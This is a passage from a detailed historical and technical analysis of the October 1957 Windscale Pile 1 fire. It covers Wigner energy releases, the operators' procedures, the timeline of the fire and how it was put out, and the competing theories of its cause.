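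After the spontaneous release, the operators decided to release the energy themselves at regular intervals, while they were watching the temperatures and had the fans ready. If they did nothing, the energy would keep building up and might be released spontaneously again, perhaps in a larger amount.

### Windscale's own measurements

Staff at Windscale also began to study their graphite. One review covered their work on Wigner energy up to 1 August 1953, less than a year after the surprise in Pile 1. A second, *A Review of Progress on Job 4040*, continued to 18 June 1954. By then, staff were routinely monitoring the energy in the graphite of both piles.

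The staff were also working on a more accurate, adiabatic method, in which the sample cannot lose heat. Harwell had used this method to test graphite from BEPO. This method shows directly whether graphite will keep warming after external heating stops, which is what an operator most needs to know before a release.

In mid-1954, researchers were still studying how energy builds up over long irradiations. The operators therefore had to set the time between releases before they knew how the stored energy would grow over the life of a pile. Routine monitoring could not show the state of all the graphite either, because samples show it only at the points they come from.

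### How the operators ran a release

The operators first shut the pile down. They then checked the thermocouples, which were their only way to measure temperatures inside the core, because a faulty one could miss a hot region or falsely indicate one.

Next they cut off the air, so that most of the heat would stay in the core.

The operators then began the nuclear heating by restarting the chain reaction at low power. They concentrated it low down at the front of the pile by choosing which control rods to withdraw, because fission is strongest where there is least boron to absorb the neutrons. The front was a sensible place to start because the graphite there held the most easily released energy. Starting low and at the front also helped the heat spread, because hot air rises and the remaining draught moved from front to back.

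Fission heated the uranium, and the heat passed through the cans and the air around them to the graphite, so the graphite warmed later than the fuel. When the graphite at the front was hot enough, its defects began to heal and released more heat. The operators then pushed the control rods back in to stop the chain reaction and let the release spread into neighbouring blocks.

A rough calculation shows why the operators relied on the release to spread through the graphite. Heating 2,000 tons of graphite by one degree takes about 2 billion joules, which a reactor running at one megawatt produces in a little over half an hour. Heating the whole core from 50 to 250 °C at two megawatts would take more than two days, even if no heat escaped. But if the graphite held an average of 200 J/g, its stored energy came to nearly five megawatt-days, about as much as the heating required. Fission only had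 to start the release in one region, provided that each region then released enough heat to set off the next.

That condition was the weak point of the method. A release could die out where the graphite held little energy, where its barriers were too high or where too much heat escaped. Once the rods were in, the operators could not control the spread directly, but they could turn on the fans to cool the core or restart the reactor to heat it again.

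The operators also had to interpret the thermocouple readings. A rise after nuclear heating ended could come either from energy released by the graphite around the thermocouple or from heat arriving from hotter fuel or a neighbouring block. The readings became easier to interpret after several hours, when the fuel and graphite temperatures had had time to even out. A reading that was still rising then was good evidence of a release nearby.

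Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Ninth graphite annealing and the accident of October 10, 1957* calls this process empirical. The operators had found a sequence that worked and repeated it. They could explain why each step should help, but they could not calculate the outcome. According to World Nuclear News' *First look at damaged Windscale pile* (2008), the people who developed the process did not fully understand it.

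### Eight releases on Pile 1

Pile 1 had undergone eight releases by the end of 1956, according to the Penney inquiry's *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*. Techniques de l'Ingénieur also describes the October 1957 release as the ninth. Nuclear Engineering International calls it the eighth, but the Penney count is better because the inquiry had access to the operators and their records.

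The operators had several times started a release by heating the pile at low power with the air cut off, then stopped the heating and returned the pile to service without a serious accident. But in 1956 one anneal failed and two succeeded only partly. Judged by these results, the method was becoming less reliable. They were the most relevant to the next release because the graphite was older each time and kept whatever damage the earlier anneals had missed.

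In the same years the operators lengthened the interval between releases from 20,000 MWd to 30,000 MWd. They let it reach 40,000 MWd before the release of October 1957, and there was a proposal to go to 50,000 MWd. The table converts these figures into days of running at the two power levels published for the piles, and into average exposure per ton of uranium, assuming that the core held about 180 tons.

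| Interval (MWd) | Status | Days at 180 megawatts | Days at 100 megawatts | Average exposure (MWd per ton of uranium) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | Early practice | 111 | 200 | 110 |
| 30,000 | Later practice | 167 | 300 | 170 |
| 40,000 | Reached in October 1957 | 222 | 400 | 220 |
| 50,000 | Proposed | 278 | 500 | 280 |

According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur, 40,000 MWd was probably the pile's longest run between releases. Longer intervals suited a plant under pressure to produce plutonium, since a pile made no useful amount while it was annealing. They may also have had a technical advantage, because graphite with more stored energy heats itself more strongly, which makes a release more likely to spread. For the same reason, though, the graphite can also get hotter.

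American measurements give a rough idea of how much hotter the graphite would become. Graphite irradiated at 30 °C stored 880 J/g after 600 MWd per adjacent ton, an average of about 1.5 J/g for each MWd per ton. At that rate, another 10,000 MWd in a Windscale pile would add about 80 J/g to the coolest graphite in an average part of the core. If all of that energy were released and no heat escaped, the graphite would become about 60 °C hotter. The real figure could easily differ by a factor of two, because the Hanford reactors had a different layout and the centre of a pile received more neutrons than the edge.

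The interval was also a flawed measure of danger, because the operators counted it from the last release even if that release had missed part of the core. After the failures of 1956, a single figure for the pile could not describe the energy stored in it. For example, if a release after 30,000 MWd missed a group of blocks and the next release came 40,000 MWd later, those blocks would by then hold energy from 70,000 MWd of running, while their neighbours would hold energy from only 40,000.

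The operators thus had direct experience of releases after 20,000 and 30,000 MWd, and the longer interval was an extrapolation from it. This might have been reasonable if the earlier releases had been complete and their results predictable, but in 1956 the releases were incomplete and their results unpredictable.

The core also changed in December 1956, when the one-inch lithium-magnesium cartridges first came into use. The eight earlier releases therefore provided very little evidence of how these cartridges would behave in a slow anneal, even though the heating procedure had not changed.

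Macmillan nevertheless described the release to Parliament as a routine maintenance operation carried out at intervals, according to Hansard. The operators did release the energy regularly, but routine maintenance normally also gives much the same result each time, and by 1956 the Wigner releases no longer did.

### The written rules

The operators were to stop the first nuclear heating at 250 °C. The release law suggests that this was hot enough to release most of the energy that a low-temperature anneal could remove. With the frequency factor that Minshall and Wickham use, an hour at 250 °C releases half the energy behind a 1.8 eV barrier and nearly all of it behind lower barriers, such as 1.6 eV. The limit was also far below 660 °C, the melting point of the aluminium fuel cans.

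But the limit applied only to temperatures the thermocouples could measure. When one part of the core reached 250 °C, another might still be at 150 °C. At that temperature, an hour is long enough to release at least half of the stored energy only where the barrier to release is about 1.5 eV or lower. Reaching the limit therefore showed that some of the core was hot enough, but the operators still had to judge whether the rest would become hot enough too.

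A minute of 14 November 1955 dealt with the opposite problem, a release that became too hot. It set progressively stronger responses at 360, 380, 400 and 415 °C. This gave the operators some protection against delay, because they did not have to debate during a release whether a given temperature was alarming. Their strongest measure was to blow air through the core, but the last two steps were at or above the temperature at which graphite begins to react with air. The rule depended on the air still removing more heat than it helped to produce.

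The operators' only formal written guidance for releasing the energy, a tricky and unreliable operation, was a memo of fewer than a hundred words, according to David Mosey's book on reactor failures. Mosey worked on safety in the Canadian nuclear industry, and Nuclear Engineering International quotes the passage.

A hundred words of instructions are too few to explain how quickly to raise the power, which thermocouples to trust or how to recognise a release that is still spreading slowly. For these, the operators had to rely on memory, the logs of earlier releases and conversations with colleagues who had been there. That can work for an experiment if the same experts attend every time, but it is poorly suited to a production plant, where the person in charge may have seen only a few releases, and perhaps none that went wrong.

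### Heating the pile a second time

When a release seemed to be dying out, the operators could restart the reactor to heat the graphite again. They had used this second nuclear heating in three earlier releases, so it was an established option before October 1957. But three cases gave them little experience, and each came at a different point in the life of the graphite.

A second heating differs from the first because the core is already warm. A defect with a barrier of 1.6 eV has a half-life of about 30 hours at 150 °C but only 17 minutes at 200 °C. If a second heating takes warm graphite from 150 to 200 °C, such defects release their energy about a hundred times as fast. The same 50 °C rise from a cold start would release almost none of their energy. The amount of nuclear heat that was safe the first time may therefore be too much the second time.

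The length of the wait matters because heat can spread slowly through irradiated graphite. If irradiation has cut the conductivity by a factor of 70, as in the British test, heat takes roughly two hours to diffuse 10 centimetres through a solid block and more than a week to cross a metre. Moving air and the release itself can carry heat faster, but a region that shows no sign of a release after a few hours may still have one later. The temperature can also fall at one thermocouple, where the stored energy has run out, while it rises a few feet away.

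A cautious rule would have required the operators to wait until every thermocouple in the core showed a falling temperature before they heated it again. They could have tested such a rule against the logs of the three earlier cases by comparing how long the staff had waited, how warm the graphite was and how fast the temperatures rose afterwards. The 1955 minute applied only from 360 °C, so it did not prevent anyone from heating a cooler core too soon. Whoever was on duty made that decision using their own judgement and their memory of three occasions when a second heating had done no harm.

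## What happened in Pile 1 from 7 to 12 October 1957?

The ninth Wigner release on Pile 1 began on the evening of Monday 7 October 1957. On Thursday afternoon the operators found uranium glowing inside the core, and they had the fire out by early Friday afternoon. *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*, for which the Penney committee examined 73 technical exhibits, gives the fullest record of the times and temperatures. Later retellings sometimes change the order of events, which changes what the operators seem to have known when they made each decision.

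### The first heating

The operators started the nuclear heating at 19.25, with the main cooling air off. During the night they stopped the chain reaction and waited for the release to spread. At about 09.00 on Tuesday 8 October they judged from the thermocouples that the graphite was generally cooling. They concluded that the release would die out unless they heated the pile again.

After the poor results of 1956, the staff had reason to expect that this anneal would fail too. If it did, the pile would go back into service with most of its stored energy still in the graphite. A second nuclear heating was a familiar remedy.

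Penney's committee studied the same temperature records and disagreed with the staff's reading. Some of the graphite was cooling, but many thermocouples still showed rising temperatures, so the release had not died out, at least in those parts of the core.

A general fall in temperature can hide places that are still heating up. If the readings from 40 of the pile's 66 graphite thermocouples had each fallen by 10 °C and the other 26 had each risen by 10 °C, the average would have fallen by about 2 °C. But with one thermocouple for every 30 tons of graphite, the 26 rising readings would have represented nearly 800 tons that was still heating up. The average was therefore a poor guide to whether it was safe to add heat, because the danger lay in the places that were already getting hotter.

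A falling temperature could mean that the graphite had released its energy and was cooling, or that it had never got hot enough to start releasing it and needed more heat. To tell these apart, the operators would have had to look at how hot each place had become and how its temperature had changed through the night.

The pile had too few thermocouples, but the committee found that the readings the staff already had showed temperatures rising. Damn Interesting instead blames the decision on inaccurate readings from badly placed instruments.

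Hampshire mentions only channel 20/53 as still getting hotter after the first heating. If only one thermocouple reading had been rising, the staff could more reasonably have treated it as a local oddity. The operators had planned the first release, but Hampshire presents it as a response to unusual heating in the core on 7 October.

### The second heating

The operators restarted the chain reaction at 11.05 on 8 October and continued nuclear heating until 17.00. This time the core was already warm, and parts of it were still releasing energy.

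The fuel warmed much faster than the graphite. Uranium needs about an eighth as much heat per gram as graphite to warm by one degree, and the pile held about 180 tons of uranium and 2,000 tons of graphite. Warming all the fuel by one degree therefore took about 1 per cent of the heat needed to do the same for all the graphite. The uranium could become dangerously hot while the graphite thermocouples showed little change.

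The Penney report gives two figures for the fastest rise in uranium temperature, 30 °C a minute and 10 °C a minute. If uranium at 250 °C had kept heating at the higher rate, the operators would have had about 14 minutes to act before it reached the melting point of its aluminium can, compared with about 41 minutes at the lower rate.

Heating the fuel at either rate took little power. Each cartridge held about 2.5 kilograms of uranium, so heating it by 30 °C a minute took about 160 watts, and by 10 °C a minute about 55 watts. In normal running an average cartridge produced between 1,400 and 2,500 watts, depending on which published power for the pile is right. The fans normally carried this heat away, but with the air almost still, a small fraction of that power could overheat the fuel.

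These were also only the fastest rises that anyone measured. Most fuel channels had no uranium thermocouple, so other cartridges may have warmed faster.

At 17.00 the operators stopped the heating. According to Hampshire, the second attempt appeared to have worked. Graphite temperatures were rising, as they should during a release, and the staff expected them to level off and then fall.

### Channel 20/53

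On Wednesday 9 October the temperature at channel 20/53 (the numbers give its position in the core) continued to rise. By late evening the graphite there had passed 400 °C, the third of the four warning levels in the 1955 minute.

The staff still thought they were dealing with a Wigner release that had become too hot in one place, for which the minute prescribed air. At 22.15 they opened the dampers, the flaps that controlled the flow of air into the pile, for about 15 minutes. They opened them three more times on Thursday 10 October: just after midnight, at 02.15 and at 05.10.

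The air cooled the graphite in most of the core, so it was removing heat there faster than the graphite and fuel produced it. Around 20/53 it removed heat only about as fast as it was produced, which held back the temperature rise until the dampers closed.

This behaviour could have meant that the graphite at 20/53 was releasing an unusually large amount of stored energy, or that something there was burning. More air should cool graphite that is only releasing stored energy, but it also gives a fire more oxygen. While the dampers were briefly open, the extra cooling could hide the extra burning.

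The first strong sign of trouble outside the core came at about 05.40, when the radioactivity measured in the chimney rose sharply. It then fell for about two and a half hours before rising again. The first rise could have been harmless, because air moving through a pile after a long still period can carry away radioactivity that has collected there, but the second rise was harder to explain this way.

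By noon the graphite at 20/53 had reached 428 °C, above the highest warning level of 415 °C. The staff opened the dampers again soon after noon and at about 13.40. Radioactivity in the chimney rose steeply, and they concluded that at least one cartridge had burst.

Such bursts kept the workforce busy throughout the piles' working life, according to a journal editorial reprinted in Lowry (2017), *Tom Tuohy, the man who saved Cumbria*. The staff switched on the shut-down fans to cool the pile, but the scanning gear jammed when they tried to use it to find the affected channel.

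Until then, the staff had followed a sensible procedure for each fault they suspected. Air was the standard remedy for an overheated release, and they also had to cool the pile before searching for a burst cartridge. But if uranium was already burning, the air would feed the fire. The staff could not tell from the thermocouples and chimney meter whether it was burning, so someone had to look inside the core.

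### The glowing channels

At about 16.30 on Thursday, Tom Hughes, one of the site's managers, went to the charge face with a colleague, both in protective clothing. They removed a plug near the hot thermocouple. Damn Interesting quotes Hughes as recalling four channels of fuel "glowing bright cherry red". Only four channels were visible through a single charge hole, so all the fuel he could see was glowing, and the fire might have extended well beyond it.

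Metal that glows cherry red is usually at about 700–800 °C. Colour gives only a rough estimate of temperature, but even 700 °C is hot enough to melt aluminium, so the cans in those channels had probably melted or burned, leaving the hot uranium exposed to the air. The graphite thermocouple that had alarmed the staff had read 428 °C at noon, several hundred degrees lower.

Some accounts state that the fire had by then been burning for about 48 hours, which would put its start near the end of the second heating, at 17.00 on 8 October. This start time is inferred from later events, because nobody saw the fuel between the second heating and 16.30 on 10 October. Radioactivity in the chimney rose sharply about 11 hours before the discovery, so cartridges had probably failed by that time, but the rise does not show when the first one failed.

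Ronald Gausden, the pile group manager, was in charge when the fire was discovered, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The general manager, Gethin Davey, telephoned his deputy, Tom Tuohy, who was at home looking after his family, who had flu. Davey was ill himself and later went home. According to *Tom Tuohy (1917-2008)*, a biography by Thomas Tuohy, Davey kept in regular touch by telephone while Tom Tuohy directed the work on site.

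Tuohy told his family to stay indoors with the windows shut. According to *Thomas Tuohy*, David Fishlock's obituary in The Independent, he discarded the badge recording his radiation dose so that nobody could send him off the job for exceeding the limit. He then climbed to the top of the pile, 80 feet up, where he could see the back of the core through inspection holes in the concrete.

From there, observers saw an obvious glow on the rear face at 18.46 and much brighter flames at 19.30. The flames were yellow at 20.00 and blue at 20.30, according to a passage from the Penney report quoted by Nuclear Engineering International. Hot graphite in a limited supply of air gives off carbon monoxide, which burns with a blue flame. The change of colour may therefore mean that the graphite had begun to react strongly, but colour alone cannot show how much was burning.

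The observers saw flames at the back of the core, although the inquiry placed the start of the accident towards the front. The air flow can explain this, because air moved from front to back and carried heat and burning gas along the channels towards the discharge face.

### Poles and a firebreak

The men at the charge face first tried to unload the burning channels in the usual way, but the cartridges would not move. Lowry quotes Tuohy's evidence to the inquiry that they had "jammed solid". The men then used steel rods and scaffolding poles as rams. Some of the poles came back red-hot, with molten metal dripping from the ends.

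Heat had distorted the cartridges, and burning could also have made them swell, because uranium dioxide takes up about twice as much space as the metal it forms from. A partly burnt cartridge could therefore jam in its channel, and it would be harder to move the longer it burned.

The men then made a firebreak by emptying the channels around the fire, where they could still move the cartridges. Removing uranium that might have ignited next could limit the spread of the fire, but could not put it out because the graphite and air remained.

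*The Nuclear Reactor Accident at Windscale-October, 1957*, an official summary, states that about 150 channels were affected on Thursday evening. The Penney inquiry also reported about 150 channels at red heat, while Tuohy estimated about 120 from his inspections. The inquiry's figure is probably better, because Tuohy was looking through holes at the top and gave the figure of 120 from memory later in life. The Independent and Nuclear Engineering International both give 120, but their accounts share so much wording that they count as one source.

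The fire affected 150 channels, about 4 per cent of the core's fuel channels. If they formed a square block, it was about 12 channels across, or a little over eight feet. To make a firebreak one channel wide around such a block, the men would have had to empty about 50 channels, containing more than a thousand cartridges.

The common figure of 11 tons of burning uranium is harder to reconcile with the count of 150 channels. At 2.5 kilograms of uranium per cartridge, 150 full channels held about eight tons, and 11 tons would have filled about 210. Either the fire spread further after the count, or the larger figure includes fuel that was damaged but not burning.

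Nuclear Engineering International's *Remote control* reports that the emergency discharge of the channels also left unknown quantities of fuel and debris in the water and air ducts.

### Carbon dioxide

The men next tried to smother the fire with carbon dioxide. Calder Hall, the nuclear power station beside the piles, used the gas as its coolant and had about 25 tonnes of it in liquid form. Around dawn on Friday 11 October, Tuohy had the gas piped into the core, but it made little difference.

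Twenty-five tonnes of gas was a small amount for a pile built to have air blown through it. At the full flow of two tons a second, it would have replaced the air for only about 12 seconds. The shut-down fans moved much less air, but even at a fiftieth of the full flow the gas would have lasted only about ten minutes. It would have been more likely to work with the fans off and the core sealed, so that air could not keep replacing it.

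Carbon dioxide also does not smother every fire. Hot magnesium can take oxygen from it and keep burning, and hot uranium can react with it too. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the gas neither weakened nor intensified the fire dramatically. This fits the chemistry better than Damn Interesting's claim that the heat freed oxygen from the gas and intensified the fire, because at 1,300 °C heat alone splits much less than 1 per cent of carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide and oxygen.

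### The decision to use water

The managers began to consider using water at about 20.30 on Thursday. They waited more than 12 hours because they feared it would make the accident worse.

Their main fear was a hydrogen explosion. Hot uranium takes oxygen from water and leaves hydrogen:

U + 2H₂O → UO₂ + 2H₂

One cartridge that reacted completely would produce about half a cubic metre of hydrogen at room temperature. All the fuel in 150 channels could produce roughly 1,600 cubic metres. Hydrogen can explode when it makes up about 4 to 75 per cent of a mixture with air. Steam also reacts with very hot graphite to produce water gas, a flammable mixture of hydrogen and carbon monoxide.

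According to Lowry, Tuohy told the inquiry, "We were quite honestly frightened of the water." An explosion could have blown out the filters at the top of the chimney.

The managers also considered whether water could restart the chain reaction. Water slows neutrons but also absorbs some of them, so its effect on *k* depends on how the fuel, graphite and water are arranged. In an intact graphite pile, water should normally lower *k* by absorbing neutrons. But some of the fuel had melted and moved, and nobody knew the new arrangement. The managers therefore could not rely on a calculation for an undamaged core.

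But waiting was also dangerous. The managers had heard that if the graphite became much hotter than 1,200 °C, it might release the stored energy that remains after heating at lower temperatures, and they thought this could ignite the whole pile. They had to allow for that possibility on the night of the fire, although British researchers later came to consider the heat from such a release insignificant.

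The temperatures left them little time to act. Damn Interesting reports a reading of 1,300 °C on Friday morning, rising by 20 °C a minute. Tuohy judged from the colour of the flames that parts of the fire were approaching the melting point of steel, about 1,500 °C. The measured temperature would have reached that point in ten minutes at the reported rate, though it can hardly have kept rising that fast for long. Both observations suggest the fire was well above the temperature the managers feared.

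Tuohy also began to worry about the concrete shield around the core. It protected the people outside from intense radiation, and prolonged heat could have weakened it until it collapsed.

His recollections contain one piece of contrary evidence. Nuclear Engineering International mentions that, after the carbon dioxide failed, there were signs the fire was abating. If so, the fire may have been close to its peak when the men turned on the water. They could not know this, and a small drop in the flames would have been a poor reason to leave several tons of uranium burning.

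### Water and the fans

The men removed the nozzles from fire hoses, attached the hoses to scaffolding poles and pushed them into channels two feet above the fire. Tuohy chose that height so that the water would run down through the burning region. At 08.55 on Friday 11 October they turned on the water, gently at first, while Tuohy stayed on the pile and listened for signs of an explosion.

No explosion followed, but the fire kept burning. The fans were still blowing, which kept the heat at the charge face bearable for the men but also supplied the fire with oxygen. At 10.10, after 75 minutes of water, Tuohy had the fans switched off, and the flames began to die down.

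A Guardian article reprinted by Lowry gives the water flow as 200 gallons a minute, which would have removed about 40 megawatts of heat if all of it had boiled. Burning eight tons of uranium completely releases about 37 billion joules, which 40 megawatts of cooling could remove in roughly a quarter of an hour. The fire lasted much longer, so probably either most of the water ran past the hottest fuel without boiling or the graphite was supplying a large amount of extra heat.

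Accounts differ over what put the fire out. *The Nuclear Reactor Accident at Windscale-October, 1957* credits the water and does not mention the fans. Hampshire calls the water unsuccessful and credits the loss of air. The flames died down only after the fans stopped, which suggests that the loss of air was the immediate cause. But by then the men had poured about 15,000 gallons into the core, and the water was still running. It cooled the fuel and graphite, and the steam would have displaced some of the remaining air. Nobody tried switching off the fans without water, so it is not known whether that would have been enough.

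By Friday morning, most of the core could probably have gone without forced air from the fans for several hours. After more than three days without normal running, the fission products were giving off about 0.3 to 0.6 megawatts of heat. Spread evenly, that would have warmed the graphite by no more than about 1 °C an hour. Some parts would have warmed faster, because the heat was not spread evenly and some of the graphite was still releasing stored energy.

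The men at the charge face depended on the fans to keep the heat away from them while they rammed cartridges, emptied channels and placed hoses. Once the hoses were in place, most of the men could leave, and the fans could be stopped without interrupting essential work. Damn Interesting recounts that Tuohy sent everyone out except himself and the fire chief.

According to the official summary, the staff used air early on to cool the graphite. That also fits the damper openings of the previous night, when they did not yet know there was a fire. Some retellings instead describe an earlier attempt to blow the fire out with the fans at full power.

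Tuohy went back to the top of the pile several times to check that the glow was fading. About five hours after the water began, he reported to Davey that the fire was out. The men kept the hoses running for about 30 hours in all, until the afternoon of Saturday 12 October, because the core was still hot enough to be dangerous. At 200 gallons a minute, that would be about 360,000 gallons of water, or 1,600 tons.

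The Wigner energy release that the operators began on Monday evening had failed in much of the core. The undamaged outer graphite still contained Wigner energy, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

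## What started the fire?

Nobody saw the fire start, and the men who fought it rammed, emptied and flooded the channels that might have shown how it began. The Penney committee considered three explanations. A uranium cartridge could have burst and oxidised, a lithium-magnesium cartridge could have failed and burned, or a pocket of graphite could have released enough stored energy to ignite. The committee preferred the uranium explanation and rejected the graphite one. Most later investigators also think a cartridge failed first, but they disagree about which kind it was and how much the graphite and its stored energy contributed.

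### Why the gauges missed the danger

During the second heating, the operators judged the fuel's temperature from thermocouples 16 feet in from the front of the pile. That position suited normal running, when the hottest fuel lay beyond the middle. But in a Wigner release the air was almost still and the operators concentrated fission near the front, so the hottest fuel was about seven feet nearer the front than the thermocouples.

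Penney's committee estimated that the true rise in temperature could have been 40 per cent greater than the recorded one. A simple calculation gives much the same figure. Fission along a channel roughly follows a cosine curve, which falls from its peak to nearly zero just beyond the ends of the core. If the curve is 28 feet long, slightly longer than the core, the power seven feet from the peak is

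cos(180° × 7/28) = cos 45° ≈ 0.71

of the maximum. Fuel at the peak then warms about 1.4 times as much as fuel at the gauge. In the pile the peak lay off centre, so this is only a rough check.

With the correction, some fuel may have reached 450 °C at the hottest point. The gauges would then have read about 335 °C if the fuel had warmed from 50 °C, or about 395 °C if it had warmed from 250 °C.

The error also meant that the operators had less time to react than the gauges indicated. At the 30 °C a minute shown on the gauges, the hottest fuel would have taken 14 minutes to heat from 250 °C to the melting point of its can. If it was actually warming at 42 °C a minute, it would have taken about 10.

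The staff cannot have learned from earlier Wigner releases that some fuel was hotter than the gauges showed. If the gauges were in the same place then, some fuel was also hotter than anyone knew during those releases, but nothing caught fire.

### A burst uranium cartridge

In the committee's preferred account, the second heating burst one or more uranium cartridges on Tuesday 8 October. Air reached the exposed metal, which oxidised, grew hotter and eventually set fire to its surroundings. The government's published version placed the failure in the lower front part of the pile and suggested that one or more cans had lost their end caps. *A Safety Assessment of the Use of Graphite in Nuclear Reactors* (Schweitzer, Gurinsky and colleagues, 1987), written at Brookhaven for the US nuclear regulator, quotes the passage.

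The committee supported its account with the record of bursts among cartridges irradiated beyond 280 MWd per tonne of uranium and with a furnace test at 400 °C. Both fit the conditions in the pile. The core had averaged about 220 MWd per ton since the previous release, so fuel that had stayed in throughout would have passed 280 in any channel running about a quarter above average power. If some fuel reached 450 °C, it was 50 °C hotter than the test furnace.

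A single burst cartridge could have done a lot of damage. A cartridge holding 2.5 kilograms of uranium releases about 11 million joules if it burns completely. That would heat its share of the core's graphite, about 28 kilograms, by roughly 300 °C if no heat escaped. The air was almost still for more than a day after the heating, as the procedure required, so little heat escaped. Schweitzer and colleagues describe failed cartridges heating their neighbours until those failed too.

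The chimney readings fit this account less well. The first sharp rise in radioactivity came only after the operators had opened the dampers four times. If uranium had been oxidising in an open can since Tuesday, the earlier rushes of air should have carried some fission products up to the meter. The metal may have been oxidising too slowly at first to release much.

### A lithium-magnesium cartridge

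The pile had not held the one-inch lithium-magnesium cartridges during any of the eight earlier releases. The second explanation is attractive mainly because it accounts for a fire in the ninth release and not before. But the ninth release differed in other ways too. The pile had gone longer than usual since its last release, and the staff had begun the second heating while parts of the core were still getting hotter.

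Penney's committee had the results of tests on the cans at 427, 440 and 450 °C. The fuel may have reached these temperatures on Tuesday, but the lithium-magnesium cartridges lay in separate, narrower channels and took their temperature mainly from the graphite. Even at 20/53, the hottest place measured, the graphite did not reach 428 °C until noon on Thursday. For a lithium-magnesium cartridge to fail first at the tested temperatures, some graphite must have been hotter than the thermocouples showed, which is quite possible because there were so few of them.

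Once alight, such a cartridge could have started a larger fire. A foot of the one-inch rod weighs about a quarter of a kilogram. Treated as pure magnesium, it would release about 6 million joules when burned, roughly half as much as a uranium cartridge ten times as heavy. It could also have burned without alerting the staff. Its main radioactive product, tritium, gives off very weak radiation, which instruments designed to find burst fuel would probably have missed. The chimney meter would then have shown no rise until the uranium nearby began to fail.

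The committee also considered traces at the chimney filter. These are poor evidence of what started the fire, because the many isotope cartridges in the burning region would have left traces whether they had started it or had only been caught in it.

Ervin's account of the decommissioning surveys gives a timeline in which damage to isotope cartridges was detected on Wednesday 9 October and damage to fuel only on Thursday. If that is right, it strongly favours the second explanation. But the timeline also puts the end of the second heating at 19.25 on Tuesday, whereas Penney's committee recorded 17.00. The first heating began at 19.25 on Monday, so some entries were probably mixed up. The timeline also doesn't explain how anyone detected the damage on Wednesday, when the staff still believed they had an overheated Wigner release.

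### A pocket of graphite

The third explanation is that part of the core, perhaps missed by earlier anneals, held so much energy that its release heated the graphite until it caught fire. This would not have required a failed cartridge.

Graphite must reach about 650 °C before it can keep burning on its own, according to Schweitzer and colleagues. They calculated that heating it to that temperature takes about 820 J/g from 50 °C and 670 J/g from 200 °C. The pile samples that Minshall and Wickham modelled held too little Wigner energy to do this, since even 500 J/g would heat graphite only to about 485 °C.

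This does not quite rule out a hotter pocket. Schweitzer and colleagues found that graphite irradiated below 70 °C could store enough energy to heat itself from 100 to 650 °C after about 500 MWd per adjacent ton. Parts of Pile 1 were cold enough, as Cross, Mullineaux and colleagues (2005), in *Resolving the Technical Uncertainties in the Decommissioning of an Accident Damaged Reactor*, put its mean graphite temperatures between 20 and 153 °C. A block that had missed one release would have gone about 70,000 MWd without an anneal, or 390 MWd per ton for an average part of the core. The figure could have passed 500 near the centre, where there were more neutrons, but the coldest graphite was at the front, where there were fewer.

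The slow rise at 20/53 is harder to explain this way. At 400 °C, defects with barriers of 2 eV release their energy in seconds, and only those near 2.5 eV last about a day. After a strong release, the graphite should therefore have reached its peak temperature and begun to cool within hours, especially with air blowing through. Instead it kept warming until Thursday noon, even though the dampers were opened repeatedly. Heat spreading from neighbouring blocks could account for part of this. Slow burning of metal explains it more easily, because the burning continues as long as there is metal and air. On this evidence, the committee was probably right to reject the pocket of graphite as the cause.

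### Verdicts since 1957

A technical committee under Sir Alexander Fleck, an industrial chemist, re-examined the accident and reported in July 1958. Macmillan told Parliament that the committee recommended a Wigner release on Pile 2, once the pile had better instruments and other modifications, followed by normal operation with some changes in procedure (Hansard (1958)). That advice makes sense if Pile 1 had overheated in a way nobody could measure, but would have been reckless if the members had believed that graphite could ignite from its stored energy alone.

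The government opened the secret papers three decades after the fire, and the historian Lorna Arnold then studied them. According to Nuclear Engineering International, she concluded that the precise cause was still unclear and that either a uranium cartridge or one making tritium might have failed. In 2005, Cross and colleagues, who worked on decommissioning Pile 1 for the UK Atomic Energy Authority, also called the cause a matter of conjecture.

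Eight years later Cross (2013) outlined another conjectural sequence, which combines all three explanations. In this sequence, poor instruments let the graphite overheat, the cans of isotope cartridges fail, and a runaway Wigner release follows, with uranium, isotope cartridges and graphite all oxidising. It differs from Penney's account mainly in its order, with the isotope cartridges failing before the fuel.

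Schweitzer and colleagues were more confident. They wrote that British investigators had at first mistakenly suspected a release of stored energy, and that later work at Brookhaven and in Britain had shown that a uranium fire was the trigger. But they also wrote that lithium-magnesium cartridges may have failed first. Their evidence against the graphite pocket as the trigger is much stronger than their evidence about which kind of cartridge failed first.

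### Did the graphite burn?

Part of this dispute is about what "burning" means. Hot graphite in air always oxidises, losing some carbon as gas. Schweitzer and colleagues reserve "burning" for oxidation that produces enough heat to sustain itself. A block that glows and loses weight only because hot uranium lies beside it is oxidising but not burning in this sense.

After the Windscale fire, Brookhaven researchers measured the conditions under which graphite burns in a reactor channel. They bored ten-foot channels through graphite blocks of the kind used in their own reactor, heated the blocks in a furnace to between 600 and just over 800 °C, and blew air through the channels at controlled rates. They kept the heaters on to minimize heat loss from the graphite, so the temperatures they found are a lower limit.

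In about 50 experiments, the graphite never heated itself strongly below 650 °C when the air entered at 30 °C, however fast the air flowed. In hotter channels, the air cooled the first stretch, but further along the graphite oxidised rapidly, giving off carbon monoxide that burned with a visible flame. Researchers at Harwell later confirmed the results. Burning also required a steady flow of air, fast enough to remove the gases the reaction produced but not so fast that it cooled the surface.

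Pile 1 met these conditions on Thursday night. The temperature reached 1,300 °C, the fans were running, and the core was full of straight channels. The blue flames seen at the back of the pile also match the experiments, in which carbon monoxide burned some way downstream of the cold inlet.

A few graphite blocks are hard to burn in the open because they radiate their heat away. In a test at Hanford, engineers played two oxyacetylene torches on a stack of three blocks for nearly an hour. The surface reached an estimated 1,650 °C, but the blocks lost only 1.3 pounds. When the engineers cut the acetylene to one torch and left its oxygen on, the hot spot beneath it quickly cooled. The test is sometimes taken to show that graphite hardly burns at all, but it doesn't reproduce conditions inside a reactor channel, where the surrounding hot graphite returns much of the heat.

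Gallego and Burchell, in their 2011 Oak Ridge review for the US regulator, repeat the view that graphite by itself neither burns nor promotes burning, though it loses weight by oxidation at very high temperatures. They were concerned with future reactors and did not re-examine the Windscale fire. A general claim about graphite on its own is also weak evidence about a core in which tons of uranium were already burning. Schweitzer and colleagues, also working for the US regulator, had earlier concluded that the fuel fire at Windscale led to a graphite fire.

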